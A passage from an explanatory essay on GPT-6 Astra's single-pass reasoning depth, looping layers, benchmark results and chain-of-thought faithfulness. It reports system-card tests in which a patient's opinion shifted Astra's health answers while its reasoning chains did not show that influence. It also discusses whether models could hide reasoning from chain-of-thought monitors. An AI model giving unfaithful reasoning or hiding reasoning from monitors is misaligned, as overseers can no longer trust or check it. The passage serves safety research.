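The first row also bears on Kurtulush's results. GSM1K's problems resemble those in GSM8K, and Astra solves nearly all of them without written steps. Astra's depth is reportedly within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If a model of that depth can solve problems of this length in a single pass, the low direct scores of smaller models are weak evidence of a limit shared by all transformers.

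### Adding one lookup at a time

Public benchmarks can leak into training data, and a model may remember part of a calculation even if it has never seen the whole question. In a blog post, Rohan Subramani reduced the first risk by writing 24 new prompts. One asks for the inventor after whom a city's airport is named, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the chemical element with that atomic number. The model must give only the element. Subramani then replaced the name of the city with longer and longer descriptions:

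| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

This tests serial depth more cleanly than sorting different problems by difficulty, because the final steps stay the same. Each added fact lowers Astra's accuracy, most sharply at the last step. The evidence is limited, since each figure comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times. A model could also skip a step if it associates, say, Belgrade directly with the inventor.

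Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer any of these in under two minutes, far less than Astra's supposed horizon. The time a person needs is therefore a poor measure of serial depth. People may spend half an hour on a problem that a network can largely solve by recognising a familiar pattern or by doing many operations at once.

Researchers disagree about what changed between Sol and Astra. Fortune (2026) relays a report that Astra uses looping, which means running some of its layers more than once, and describes OpenAI researchers' criticism that the coverage caused undue alarm. Subramani suspects that looping matters a great deal. An ordinary network can't look up a city's airport if the layers that store facts about airports come before the layer where it works out the city, but a looped network can run those earlier layers again. Raschka thinks better training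 and data contributed more, though he cites experiments that fit Subramani's idea, in which looping improved multi-step mathematics without increasing the number of facts a model could store. Outsiders have no unlooped version of Astra to compare, so the question remains open.

### The same model with steps

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, with steps, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at an estimated 40 minutes per task. These tasks differ from the ones the model answered directly, so the score does not measure how much the steps add.

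A model can still work in intermediate steps when its reasoning is turned off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a set of interactive puzzles at different levels of reasoning effort. In a set-up that preserves the model's earlier state, Astra scored 96.7% with effort set to "none" and 99.9% with it set to "high". In a simpler set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to, the scores were 35.2% and 54.8%. Even at "none", the model makes a move, sees the result and continues from there, so its moves and notes serve as intermediate steps. These scores are therefore weak evidence of what it can do in one pass.

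### Useful steps and faithful steps

A large gain from writing steps doesn't show that the steps describe how the model reached its answer. Valmeekam and colleagues' small models did as well with traces from the wrong maze as with correct ones. William Merrill, who proved many of the theorems about chain of thought, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that nothing guarantees that the written steps mean anything. In the same article, Pavel Izmailov, who works on reasoning models, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought.

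Testing faithfulness is difficult because nobody knows the true cause of most answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a method from Guan and colleagues (2025) that avoids this problem by introducing a known cause. The experimenters change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and measure whether the model's answers shift. A second model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the change influenced the answer.

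Astra's chains of thought revealed less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they were shorter and more often empty. In most of the affected tests, the gap closed once the chains were equally long. It remained on health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chains of thought seemed independent of it. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did. The shift is also an average over many answers, so it is hard to prove that any single chain is false.

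Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a reason to expect some honesty on long tasks. An ordinary transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory when a task needs more serial computation than one pass allows, so someone reading the chain can see part of the reasoning. They add that models tend to think aloud even when they don't have to, but Astra's empty chains suggest this habit is less dependable.

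The theorems support the first half of this argument by showing that intermediate results must pass through the tokens. But those tokens could be in any code, and whether people can read them depends on training. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring, as OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text. However, the argument covers only tasks too long for a single pass, and the UK institute's tests suggest that the direct-answering horizon grew about tenfold with Astra.
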